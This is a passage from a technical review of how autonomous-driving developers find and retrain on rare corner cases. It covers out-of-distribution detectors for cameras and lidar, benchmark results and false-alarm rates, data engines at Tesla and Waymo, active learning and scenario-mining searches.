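No published study appears to have tested whether a higher coverage score before release predicts fewer failures on the road. In the closest experiment, Braat and colleagues trained a planner on the Singapore data and tested it on scenes from Boston. Errors tended to be smaller where their competence score was higher, but the score's correlations with four measures of error were between −0.09 and −0.10, so it accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The share of predictions that ended more than two metres from the true position rose between the lowest and the middle scores.

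That result does not isolate coverage, because the score also includes complexity. The nine patterns also don't record which side of the road traffic drives on, which is the left in Singapore and the right in Boston. The method therefore counts a Boston intersection as familiar if the planner was trained on enough intersections in Singapore.

Poh and colleagues found stronger evidence that some kinds of coverage matter, since models did much better at places their training drives had passed. However, none of the grids or catalogues above includes individual streets as an attribute, so this result does not validate those scores.

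Outside driving, the evidence is mixed. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used coverage of combinations to choose training images of handwritten digits, and the resulting models performed robustly. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. But in a pilot study with several older types of machine-learning model, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that uneven frequencies of combinations sometimes lowered and sometimes raised performance, and that adding data did not always remove the effect.

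## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar objects and conditions in sensor data

A detector of unfamiliar inputs learns what ordinary recordings look like, usually from the data that trained the perception models, and scores each new recording by how much it differs. Engineers call an input that differs too much anomalous or out-of-distribution. Because the detector doesn't need a list of conditions, it could in principle flag one that nobody thought to list. Experiments have to measure how many unfamiliar inputs it catches and how many ordinary ones it flags by mistake.

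### Prediction error in video

Bolte and colleagues score a video by how badly a model predicts it:

1. A network takes the last few frames and predicts the current one.
2. Software subtracts the real frame from the prediction, which gives an error e for every pixel.
3. A second network assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes. The software sets the error to zero unless the class is movable, such as a person, car or bicycle.
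4. It squares the remaining errors, weights them by their height in the image and adds them up.

The score for a frame is

Σ e² × (1 − h / (H − 1))

where h is the pixel's row, counted from the bottom, and H is the number of rows. An error in the bottom row counts in full, one halfway up counts half, and one in the top row counts for nothing. The weighting is a rough substitute for distance, since things near the car usually appear low in the picture.

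The software then rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Some frame in every batch of recordings will therefore score 1, even if nothing unusual happened. The scores can rank the frames in a batch, but they can't show whether the batch contains a corner case.

The team knew of no driving videos with labelled corner cases, so they could not measure a detection rate. They instead showed results for a demonstration video from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 mostly German cities. A woman who suddenly crossed the road in a bend received the highest score, and she is a convincing corner case. A nearby oncoming car also scored high, though it is ordinary traffic. The prediction network had been trained on only two other short videos, which may be why it predicted the car poorly.

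### Other ways to score an image

The simplest alternative uses the model's own uncertainty. A perception network outputs a probability for each class, and the detector flags pixels where even the highest probability is low. But networks tend to be overconfident about objects missing from their training data, as Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. Bayesian methods try to correct this by running the network several times with random parts switched off, or by running several separately trained networks, and measuring how much the outputs vary, but the repeated runs make them slow.

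Reconstruction methods compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. A network trained on ordinary streets should rebuild those well and unfamiliar things badly, so the difference between the two images is used as the anomaly score. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner) describes a variant that first reduces the image to a map of classes and then generates a new image from the map alone. This might catch the pedestrian in a yellow raincoat. If the network has labelled the coat as a traffic sign, the new image will show a sign where the original shows a person. An uncertainty score would miss the same mistake if the network gave the wrong label high confidence.

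Other detectors measure distance or density in feature space. A network turns the image, or each patch of it, into a list of numbers, and the detector checks how close that list is to the lists from the training data.

Segmentation of unknown objects goes further and outlines each one. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, combine this with density. Two large vision networks compute features z for each patch, and further models estimate how likely those features would be for each known class. The overall likelihood is

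p(z) = Σ p(z | class) × P(class)

where P(class) is the share of that class in the training data. A patch with a low value resembles nothing the models know. A general-purpose outlining program, SAM 3, then divides the image into segments, and the detector averages the scores within each. Finally, SAM 3 looks for road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and the detector gives these areas the lowest score in the image.

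The last step removes false alarms such as drawings on the road, but it could also hide corner cases. A tree that a storm has blown onto the street is vegetation, so it would probably get the lowest score. One of the team's tests, on real images of lost objects, gives some reason for concern. The two SAM 3 steps raised average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%, but they also raised the share of normal pixels flagged when the detector finds 95% of the anomalous ones, from 2.5% to 11.0%. This would happen if the steps improved the scores of most objects but wrongly lowered the scores of a few others.

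Researchers disagree about whether to train detectors on anomalies. Breitenstein and colleagues advise against it for unknown objects, because a detector may learn to find only the kinds it was trained on. Several later methods still train on substitutes for anomalies, such as objects from unrelated photographs. SAFe uses no substitutes and reaches an average precision of 95.5% on a test of road obstacles, compared with 95.1% for the best of these methods. The difference is too small to settle whether training on anomalies helps.

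### Matching detectors to corner cases

Breitenstein and colleagues also matched the methods to their five levels of corner case. The table summarizes their advice, which is based on their reading of the literature, not a comparative test.

| Level | Suitable methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Prediction error for dead pixels, a trained classifier for overexposure | A dead pixel stays in place while the scene moves |
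| Domain | Comparison of features, or of generated images, with the training data | Snow or a new country changes the whole image |
| Object | Uncertainty for each pixel, or generating the image again | The output should show where the unknown object is |
| Scene | Counting objects, or Bayesian uncertainty | The objects are familiar but their number or place is odd |
| Scenario | Prediction error over several frames | Each frame may look normal by itself |

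No method suits every level. A developer who runs only a detector for unknown objects has no check for unusual weather or for a car that swerves without warning.

### Unfamiliar weather and places

Schmidt and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of detectors that work on whole images. They define a corner case as a sample with near-zero probability under the training data, and they distinguish two types. A semantic corner case is a new object in an otherwise ordinary image, such as a bear on a familiar street. A co-variate corner case is an image that looks different overall but contains the same kinds of things, such as the same street in snow. If x is the image and y is its label, a semantic case has P(y) ≈ 0 while the image as a whole remains plausible, and a co-variate case has P(x) ≈ 0 but P(y) > 0.

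For co-variate cases, they pass each image through the first part of a segmentation network and average the resulting features over all positions. This leaves one list of numbers, Z, per image. They then compute one of two scores:

- The nearest-neighbour score is −‖Z − Z₅₀‖², where Z₅₀ belongs to the 50th most similar training image. The further away that image is, the more unusual the new one.
- The Gaussian-mixture score comes from fitting a sum of bell-shaped distributions to the training images and reading off the density at Z.

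Using the 50th neighbour keeps a few unusual training images from making a condition look familiar. If the training set held 20 snowy images, a new snowy image would lie close to those 20, but its 50th neighbour would probably show a dry street, so the detector would still flag the new image.

The team trained on Cityscapes, which contains no bad weather, and compared these scores with the average pixel uncertainty of two segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%.

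| Test images | Gaussian mixture | Nearest neighbour | Uncertainty, U3HS | Uncertainty, Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 99.8% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 70.2% |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 99.9% | 99.9% | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| A2D2, another German dataset | 99.9% | 99.9% | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| Cityscapes with artificial rain | 99.1% | 98.9% | 44.6% | 49.7% |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 84.5% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 66.0% |

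Average uncertainty often did worse than guessing. U3HS usually gave Indian roads lower uncertainty than the streets it had trained on. Reversing its score would give 90.5%, but doing the same for Prior2Former would worsen its result on the same images, so a developer could not know in advance whether to reverse the score. Schmidt and colleagues explain that both networks estimate uncertainty to find small unknown objects, and that averaging over all pixels erases the pattern.

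The near-perfect density scores are less impressive than they look because the Indian, bad-weather and A2D2 images all come from other cameras, and the detector may partly be recognizing the camera. Schmidt and colleagues suggest differing sensors as the likely reason artificial rain scored slightly lower. They also included A2D2 as an example of a minor change, yet the detector separated it from Cityscapes as reliably as it did Indian roads. A developer using this detector might get an alarm for every image after changing camera suppliers.

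Averaging over the image also makes the score insensitive to small objects. When the team covered part of each image with a white box, the detector did not reliably detect boxes smaller than 0.7% of the image, and the team excluded them from the analysis. A pedestrian 130 pixels tall and 45 wide fills less than 0.3% of a two-megapixel image. This kind of score could well detect the rain, but it therefore cannot be expected to detect the yellow raincoat.

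### Light fog and dense fog

The poor result on artificial fog has a partly reassuring explanation. Schmidt and colleagues measured how well the two networks segmented the scene at three fog densities, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres by the usual formula. Accuracy is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes.

| Visibility | AUROC of the fog detector | Normal images flagged when it finds 95% of foggy ones | Accuracy, Prior2Former | Accuracy, U3HS |
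|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 67.8% | 84.3% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 300 m | 87.2% | 44.8% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 150 m | 98.5% | 7.0% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

Light fog is hard to detect, but it has little effect on the networks' performance. Each network scores about seven points lower in the densest fog than in the lightest, and the detector recognizes the densest fog far more reliably. A useful detector should behave this way, but the experiment covers only one artificial effect at three densities, which is limited evidence for a general rule.

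For new objects alone, Schmidt and colleagues show only example pictures, of a frisbee and a bear, and refer to the original papers on the two networks for measurements. To measure how well the networks find new objects in fog, they added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a set of street scenes with objects lying on the road. With U3HS set to detect 95% of object pixels, even the lightest fog raised the share of normal pixels it wrongly flagged from 26% to 45%. Prior2Former's share stayed between 15% and 18% at every fog density, and its average precision rose slightly. A developer therefore can't tell from a fog alarm whether a particular model has become worse at finding obstacles.

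### Benchmarks for unknown objects

Lost and Found dates from 2016 and uses the same recording set-up as Cityscapes. Its 1,203 test images are video frames from only 13 scenes and show nine types of object. It labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training data. Fishyscapes corrects some of these labels and adds a second set, in which software pastes objects into Cityscapes images.

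Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan to get more variety. Its anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web, each of a different scene with at least one object from outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as an animal or an unknown vehicle. Its obstacle track has 327 images of roads with objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on them, and any object on the road, known or unknown, counts as an obstacle. At least three people reviewed each labelled image. The labels are secret, so researchers must submit their detectors' outputs for scoring.

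CODA, another benchmark, consists of 1,500 real scenes picked from existing driving datasets and marks unusual objects with boxes instead of pixel masks.

Delić and colleagues compared many detectors on several of these benchmarks and on ISSU, a larger benchmark from 2025. The table gives the highest average precision in each comparison. The ISSU results are for detectors trained on Cityscapes and tested on video.

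| Benchmark | Best detector | Average precision | Normal pixels flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | SAFe | 99.6% | 0.004% |
| Fishyscapes, real lost objects | UNO with SAM 3 | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | SAFe | 95.5% | 0.04% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | UNO | 96.3% | 2.0% |
| ISSU, obstacles | SAFe | 85.8% | 4.8% |
| ISSU, anomalies | UNO | 37.2% | 92.4% |

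The older benchmarks seem almost solved, unlike the newest one. UNO's score drops from 96.3% on one test to 37.2% on another test of the same task. To find 95% of the anomalous pixels in ISSU's videos, UNO has to flag nearly the whole image.

Scores for whole objects are also much lower than scores for pixels. Delić and colleagues tested SAFe on outlining each obstacle separately in the obstacle images. Its average precision was 41.7% when the outlines had to fit well and 66.7% when they only had to overlap the object by half. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports object-level F1 scores of 70.1% for obstacles and 48.7% for anomalies with its own detector. Pixel scores favour large objects, and anomalies in the anomaly track fill between 0.5% and 40% of an image, so the largest can count 80 times as much as the smallest.

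Processing time limits where a developer can use these detectors. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres, so SAFe could only work offline. Processing a million images would take one graphics processor 89 days.

### Lidar and radar

When Bogdoll and colleagues surveyed anomaly detection in 2022, public benchmarks existed only for cameras. Some lidar methods measured the weather. One network learned to place dry scans close to a central point in feature space and rainy scans further away. In simulation, this distance had a rank correlation of up to 0.82 with the intensity of the rain. Other lidar methods looked for unknown objects by matching points to typical examples of known classes and grouping those that didn't match.

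Radar research mostly studied ghost targets, which are false echoes from guardrails and smooth walls. In one study, the best of several classifiers correctly sorted real from false detections 91.2% of the time. Such a classifier can help clean up the signal, but the result doesn't show whether radar can reveal an unfamiliar object.

Lidar now has a benchmark, Spotting the Unexpected, with real unexpected objects on roads. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested a detector that adds information from eight cameras to the lidar data. The detector reached an average precision of 35.7%, against 27.5% for the best earlier method in their comparison. It processes about 22 scans per second on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for a car.

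Zhang and colleagues credit the camera images for the improvement, but their own checks suggest that much of it doesn't depend on what the cameras record at that moment. The lidar model alone scored 30.0%. Training the added layers without any images raised the score to 33.0%. When the finished detector received images from another part of the same drive, it scored 35.0%, less than a point below its score with the right images.

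The benchmark also shows how misleading AUROC can be. The detector scores 97.2%, but only 45 of the roughly 99,000 points in an average scan belong to an unexpected object. To find 95% of those, the detector also flags about 10,500 normal points per scan, or 247 for each point it correctly flags.

### How rarity multiplies false alarms

The same problem affects whole frames. Suppose one frame in 100,000 shows a corner case, and a detector finds 95% of the corner cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other frames. Ten million frames contain 100 corner cases. The detector flags 95 of them and about 100,000 ordinary frames, which is roughly 1,050 false alarms for each true one. In general,

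false alarms per true alarm = f × (1 − p) / (d × p)

where p is the share of frames with a corner case, d is the detection rate and f is the share of ordinary frames that the detector flags. To get down to one false alarm per true alarm, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.00095%, or one ordinary frame in 105,000.

A detector can score well on a benchmark with many anomalies and still raise mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. The imaginary detector, for example, would have an AUROC of about 97% or more. In a test with real bad weather, Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian mixture flags only 0.33% of normal images when it finds 95% of the unfamiliar ones. If one image in 100,000 were unfamiliar, it would still raise about 350 false alarms for each true one.

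Average precision is more sensitive to false alarms, but it depends on how common anomalies are in the test. Anomalies cover 13.8% of all pixels in SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track. When UNO finds 95% of these and flags 2.0% of the normal pixels, about 89% of the pixels it flags are anomalous. If anomalies covered 0.1% of the pixels and both detection rates stayed the same, fewer than 5% would be. Anomalies could cover far less than 0.1% of the pixels recorded over a whole day of driving.

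*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) argues for treating road obstacle segmentation as a video task, because an unusual object in one frame will probably appear in the next ones too. A detector could therefore ignore alarms that last for only one frame. Requiring two in a row would cut false alarms from 1% to 0.01% if they were independent, but they usually aren't, because an odd patch of asphalt looks odd in every frame until the car has passed it.

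At ten frames per second, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises one false alarm every ten seconds on average, which is far too often for the car to brake or call for help each time. Offline, a developer can limit the work by reviewing only the highest-scoring frames, such as the top thousand.

### Chosen and pasted anomalies

Benchmark builders decide what counts as unusual and tend to pick clear cases. Chan and colleagues excluded ambiguous regions from scoring. They also left 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their experiments because these looked too different from the training data. These exclusions make the comparison between detectors cleaner, but a car will also meet obstacles in snowstorms unless its operational design domain (ODD) excludes such weather.

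Pasted objects may be easier to find than real ones. PixOOD, a detector in Delić and colleagues' comparison, scored 96.6% on the pasted objects in Fishyscapes and 40.6% on the real ones before SAM 3 improved its output. Pasting can leave traces such as unnatural edges or lighting. But the objects in the two sets also differ in kind and size, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of pasting alone.

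The benchmarks are also small. A detector that found the anomaly in all 100 images of the anomaly track could still miss up to about 3% of similar anomalies, by the 3/n bound that applies to unseen events. That bound covers only anomalies like those in the photographs, which may not represent ordinary hazards well because people may be more likely to post a picture of an elephant on a road than of a torn tyre.

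Chan and colleagues define anomalies as objects that fit none of the known classes, and explicitly exclude a car in a new colour. This definition leaves out corner cases in which a familiar object looks unfamiliar. In the anomaly track, a detector that flagged a pedestrian's yellow raincoat would lose points, even if the car's perception model had mistaken the pedestrian for a traffic sign. A high score on this track is therefore no evidence that a detector can find such cases.

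### Unfamiliar but harmless

A more basic objection is that unfamiliar objects are not necessarily dangerous. An aircraft in the sky is hard to predict but usually irrelevant to driving, so the detector of Bolte and colleagues also considers an object's type and position. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan instead tests whether a method can detect anything on the road, familiar or not. This is closer to what a car needs to detect, but it leaves out a child on the sidewalk who is about to run into the street.

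Some evidence links unfamiliar data to model errors. Apart from the fog experiment, Bogdoll and colleagues describe a study in which an autoencoder scored how much new recordings differed from its training data. Ranking datasets by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much a segmentation model's performance dropped. This result supports using the score to decide which recordings to examine first, but it concerns averages over many images, and a single unusual image may cause no errors.

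A familiar situation can be dangerous without being flagged, which is worse for safety than flagging an unfamiliar but harmless one. If a dataset contains thousands of streets with parked cars, another such street will correctly get an ordinary density score, even though a child might run out from behind a car.

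## Searching recorded driving for rare cases and retraining on them

A detector that ranks recordings by how unusual they are gives a developer a list of things to look at. To change how the car drives, the developer also has to label the useful ones, retrain the model and release a new version. This loop is the data engine, which usually has six steps:

1. Triggers: software in the car saves a stretch of driving when something notable happens, such as hard braking, a human taking over, or two sensors disagreeing about an object.
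2. Upload: the car sends the saved stretch to the company.
3. Search: engineers look through the stored recordings for more cases of the same kind.
4. Labelling: a large model, too slow to run in the car, proposes labels, and people check some of them.
5. Retraining: the developer adds the new examples to the training set and trains the model again.
6. Regression tests: the new version has to handle the cases that earlier versions handled.

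Rare cases can be lost at each step between recording and retraining. If triggers save half of the cases of one kind, the search finds 40% of those saved, and 90% of those found are labeled correctly, only 18% reach the training set with correct labels.

### What companies say about their data engines

By early 2026, Tesla's data engine had taken in more than 9 billion miles of driving under human supervision, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm. Tesla was aiming for 10 billion before letting the cars drive unsupervised. Mileage totals don't show how many useful examples the driving contained. Rivian, another American carmaker, uses lidar recordings from its customers' cars.

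Human supervision makes some failures easy to find, because each takeover marks a moment to review. But the takeover also prevents anyone from seeing what the software would have done. Waymo argues that some novel situations are revealed only by driving without a human supervisor, because supervisors may resolve them without noticing. The argument is plausible, though it also favours Waymo's business.

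At Waymo, the search starts with the Critic, the model that reviews driving logs. It looks for unsafe or illegal driving, uncomfortable braking and clumsy turns. Waymo says the Critic examines the millions of miles its cars drive each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. The best version of the model is too large to run on that much driving, so Waymo trains a smaller one to copy its judgements.

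A flagged event can't go straight into the training set, because it records the car's mistake. Waymo therefore generates a better response to the same situation and trains the driving model on that. It then tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed, and releases it only after a safety review. A second loop runs entirely in simulation, where the driving model practises and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

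Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from the same underlying model, so they could share a blind spot, such as mistaking a person in a yellow raincoat for a sign. Complaints from riders and residents, which Waymo also uses, don't have this weakness. Waymo's two accounts give no figures for how many problems the Critic misses or how many of its alarms are false.

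### Selecting by disagreement and by density

Most of the recordings have no human labels, and labelling them all would cost too much. In active learning, a model trained on the labelled part helps to choose what people should label next. One common method trains several copies of a detector from different random starting points and looks for objects on which they disagree. If detector j gives object i a confidence of s_ij, the disagreement among N detectors is the variance

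v_i = (1/N) × Σ (s_ij − mean of s_i)²

A detector's score is 0 if it misses the object. If five detectors all give the object a score of 0.9, the variance of the scores is 0. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, the variance is 0.14, and the object moves up the list.

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, proposed a different score at Waymo. They take the detector's internal features x for each vehicle it finds and estimate how common such features are. To do so they train a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from x to a point z in a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density is then

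log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The first term is easy to calculate, and the second corrects for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around x. The rareness score is −log p(x), so a vehicle in a region a thousand times sparser scores 6.9 higher. The rarest vehicles in Waymo's public dataset included flatbed trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, though a few were labelling errors.

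As with automatic searches for label errors, neither score covers an object that no detector has found.

### What 1,268 labelled tracks changed

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of human labels for each. They trained a detector on a tenth of the training scenes and treated the rest as unlabelled. They then used each method to choose 1,268 tracks (each track is one vehicle followed through a scene) for people to label, about 3% of the tracks in the unlabelled scenes. The detector labelled the other vehicles, and the team retrained it on the combined data. Vehicles longer than 7 metres, less than 4% of the total, stood in for rare cases.

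The table gives average precision after retraining.

| How the tracks were chosen | All vehicles | Regular vehicles | Large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.3% | 88.1% | 35.5% |
| Worst detection errors (needs the true labels) | 86.5% | 87.5% | 34.1% |
| Largest predicted boxes | 86.5% | 87.1% | 49.8% |
| Lowest feature density | 88.2% | 88.8% | 48.3% |

Selecting tracks by density raised precision on large vehicles by almost 13 points over random selection, and on regular vehicles by less than a point. About 388 of the tracks selected by density showed large vehicles, compared with about 33 of those selected at random. If the random sample is typical, the unlabelled data held roughly 1,100 tracks of large vehicles, so the method found about a third of them.

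Choosing the largest boxes did slightly better on large vehicles but was a point worse than random selection on regular ones. It also works only for a kind of rarity the developer has already thought of, whereas the density score did not require the developer to specify size.

The best result combined density with a filter for hard examples and a stronger model for automatic labelling. It reached about 57% on large vehicles, compared with 43.6% when that labelling model was used without the extra human labels. With twice the budget, the detector matched one trained with human labels for every recording. That fully labelled detector still scored much lower on large vehicles (60.2%) than on regular ones (90.0%).

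These results are encouraging, but only for moderately rare cases. A group that makes up a few percent of vehicles is far more common than unexpected events that occur once in millions of miles, and the experiment can't show whether the same methods would find those events.

### Rare and hard

The poor result for detection errors is surprising at first, since that method had exact information about where the detector failed. Jiang and colleagues explain it by separating rare examples from hard ones. A flatbed trailer 20 metres away may be rare but easy. The sensors record it clearly, and the detector fails only because its training data included too few. A car far down the road behind a hedge may return only a handful of lidar points, and training on a thousand more labelled examples won't supply the missing points.

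Disagreement between detectors picks up both kinds. Selecting by disagreement alone gave a precision of 86.9% on all vehicles, slightly below random selection. The team then kept only objects that had more than 200 lidar points and were less than 50 metres away. The share of large vehicles among the chosen tracks rose from 13.7% to 24.6%, and overall precision reached 88.6%.

This filter makes sense for deciding how to spend a labelling budget, but not for deciding what matters to safety. A car at 80 km/h needs about 57 metres to stop, so the filter discards some objects that the car should already be braking for. Cases that are both rare and hard, such as an overturned trailer at night beyond the headlights, may need better sensors or a lower speed as well as more data.

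### Searching by description

Engineers who know which rare case they want can search recorded driving for it with a text description. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tests this kind of search with 10,000 text queries on 1,000 short recordings from Argoverse 2. A query might describe a vehicle turning left across the car's path in the rain. A system must then determine whether this happens, when, and which vehicle does it.

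The simplest use of a vision-language model is to compare a picture of each object with the query. Davidson and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match. They also had a large language model translate each query into a short program. The program combines 28 ready-made functions, such as "turning" or "changing lanes", and runs on object tracks extracted by a perception system. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the method finds the right objects, follows them and gets the times right.

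| Method | Human-labelled tracks | Tracks from a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Return every object of the named class | 21.4 | 19.2 |
| Match images and text with CLIP | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| Run a generated program | 64.8 | 50.1 |

On a detector's tracks, matching with CLIP did worse than a method that returned every car whenever the query mentioned a car. A cropped picture of one vehicle doesn't show how it is moving or what is around it. The programs did much better, but they were far from perfect even with human-labelled tracks. When Davidson and colleagues used a language model to write programs for the test itself, a common error was reversing a relation, such as finding cars in front of bicycles instead of bicycles in front of cars. The search programs also failed on weather and light, for which no function existed.

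Teams in the 2026 competition on this dataset filled some of these gaps. In *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added functions that ask a vision-language model about weather, colours, pedestrians' actions and carried objects. Together with more reliable functions for movement, these raised their score on validation data from 24.0 to 31.5. Their system then runs each program on real recordings and gives the language model a summary of the results so it can fix mistakes, which added another 2.5 points. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a coding agent writes the programs and a vision-language model removes false alarms.

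The winning team scored 38.5 in 2026, compared with 53.4 in 2025, but the two scores are probably not comparable. A single generated program, run on tracks from the same research team, scored 50.1 in 2025 and 22.1 in 2026 with a newer language model, which suggests the test became harder.

Cao and colleagues had the highest balanced accuracy for picking out the right moments, at 77.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of moments with the described event that the system finds and the share of moments without it that the system leaves out. If both shares are 77.2% and the event occurs in one moment in 10,000, the search returns about 3,000 wrong moments for every right one. People or a second model would have to sort through them.

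Speed is another obstacle. Davidson and colleagues say their method is too slow for real use, and their 1,000 recordings contain about 4.2 hours of driving. Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving for its dataset of rare situations. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that would be about 60,000 times as many hours.

### How Waymo selected its rare situations

Xu and colleagues mostly used hand-written rules to find rare cases for that dataset. The rules ran on labels that Waymo's software had already produced, including objects, tracks, maps and predicted movements. They covered situations such as a cyclist losing control nearby, an animal on the road or an emergency vehicle blocking the way. The team also used Google's Gemini model to search for scenes with particular unusual objects. Those scenes went into a category called Spotlight, which Waymo describes as manually selected. The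 finished dataset has eleven categories.

Human reviewers kept about 30% of what the automatic search returned, which measures its precision. Its detection rate is unknown, and measuring it would require people to review a sample of the 99.9% of miles that the search rejected. For example, no rule about cyclists could have found a scene if the perception software failed to detect the cyclist.

Xu and colleagues also had Gemini rate how rare the scenes in several datasets were, and their own dataset scored much higher than the others. This is weak evidence, because Gemini had helped select some of the scenes.

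### What current models score

The dataset's main score compares a model's planned path with three paths that human raters have marked. The raters start at 10 and deduct two points for each problem of safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. If the model's path is close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's mark, s. Otherwise its score is

s × 0.1^(d − 1)

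where d is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance. At speeds above 11 metres per second, the allowed sideways distance after three seconds is 1 metre. A model 1.2 metres to the side of a path marked 10 therefore gets 6.3 for that moment. The software takes the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

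In 2025 the best of the models that Xu and colleagues describe scored 7.986. The highest published score now appears to be 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, break the results down by category:

| Model | Overall | Construction | Intersections | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGDriver | 8.110 | 8.768 | 8.224 | 8.100 | 7.854 |
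| DriveMA | 8.075 | 8.595 | 8.108 | 8.055 | 7.893 |
| NTR | 7.998 | 8.949 | 8.106 | 7.978 | 7.813 |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 7.956 | 7.711 | 7.592 | 7.321 |

NTR is the best of the four in construction zones but third overall, so a developer who compared only overall scores would miss its advantage there. Spotlight scenes are harder than the rest. *DriveMA* (2026) reports that a smaller version of its model scored 8.060 overall and 7.251 on Spotlight.

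These averages can't be read as safety levels. The minimum score is 4, so a path into a pedestrian can score the same as a harmless path that resembles none of the rated ones. If all scenes counted equally, an average of 8.135 could include up to 31% of scenes at the minimum, with the rest at 10. The test is also open-loop, so it doesn't show what would have happened after the car started along its path.

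Training on such scenes helps, but by an uncertain amount. When Xu and colleagues trained a simple model further on their rare segments, its score on an internal test rose from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding pictures from more cameras raised it by another 0.08. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a much larger gain, from 7.78 to 8.27 on the public validation scenes. But its model had not been adjusted to Waymo's data before this training, so part of the gain may come from adapting to Waymo's cameras and routes. Neither comparison includes a model trained on the same number of ordinary Waymo segments, which would show how much of the gain is due to rarity.

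### Writing down what the model should manage

These searches all look for unusual content or known failures. Heller and Gurung (2022), in *Highly Automated Corner Cases Extraction*, instead look for failures the developer can't explain. They define a corner case as an input on which a model does unexpectedly badly, and require data scientists to state what they expect.

Researchers tested the method on a network that outlines pedestrians, using 58,809 pedestrians in computer-generated street scenes. A data scientist first suggests something that might make pedestrians harder to outline, such as darkness. Software then learns the 10th percentile of the network's performance at each brightness level. If the network outlines a pedestrian badly in a dark image, that result is expected, and the software removes the pedestrian from the list of possible corner cases. A pedestrian outlined equally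 badly in a well-lit image falls below the 10th percentile and stays on the list. The data scientist examines the remaining pedestrians, thinks of another cause and adds a rule for it, so the list keeps only pedestrians that fall below the 10th percentile for every rule.

Heller and Gurung found eight such causes, including distance, contrast with the background and partial cover by cars or plants. Together, the rules left about 0.15% of the pedestrians as corner cases. To check the rules, the team altered images to make the network perform worse. As expected, heavy darkening produced few new corner cases because the rules already accounted for brightness, while random noise, which no rule covered, produced many.

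The remaining pedestrians mostly wore muted colours, so the team tested a ninth rule based on clothing colour. It added almost nothing, because the dataset had very few people in bright clothes. The team learned of this shortage by testing the rule, but the method would have had little chance of explaining the trouble with yellow raincoats.

The definition also excludes expected failures, such as missing a pedestrian in the dark. That pedestrian is in as much danger as one the network misses in daylight, and Heller and Gurung note that darkness still matters for a safety argument. The method needs accurate labels for every pedestrian, so it suits test sets better than raw fleet recordings.

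### After the case is in the training set

A model may still handle a corner case poorly after the training set includes it. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the training data already included large vehicles, and precision was still only 35.5% when random selection added about 33 more tracks of them. With about 388 more, it reached 48.3%. These figures don't give a general target, because the number of examples needed depends on how varied the cases are and how much the model can carry over from common ones. A few hundred examples might be enough for people in yellow coats, who resemble other people, but overturned trucks may need more because they have less in common with anything else in the data.

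Fixing one case can also harm another, because the model handles every case with the same parameters. If a developer adds hundreds of examples of people in yellow coats to the training data but none of yellow signs, the car could start to mistake signs for people and brake for them. The results for large vehicles are consistent with this. Selecting data by box size improved performance on large vehicles but did worse on regular vehicles than random selection, whereas selecting by density improved both. *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for repeated updates to learned planners, where such side effects could build up across releases.

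Regression tests can catch large side effects, but catching small ones takes many test cases. If a new version handles all 50 recorded cases of one kind, its failure rate on such cases could still be almost 6%, by the 3/n bound. The tests should also include situations that resemble the fixed one but need a different response, such as the yellow signs. The test recordings have to stay out of the training data.

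### Cases the fleet never recorded

A search can return only situations that the cars recorded and that a trigger, score or query picked out. A developer can record a situation it knows is missing, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin, but it has to wait for a car to encounter one that nobody has thought of. Waymo writes that finding every edge case on the road is impossible.

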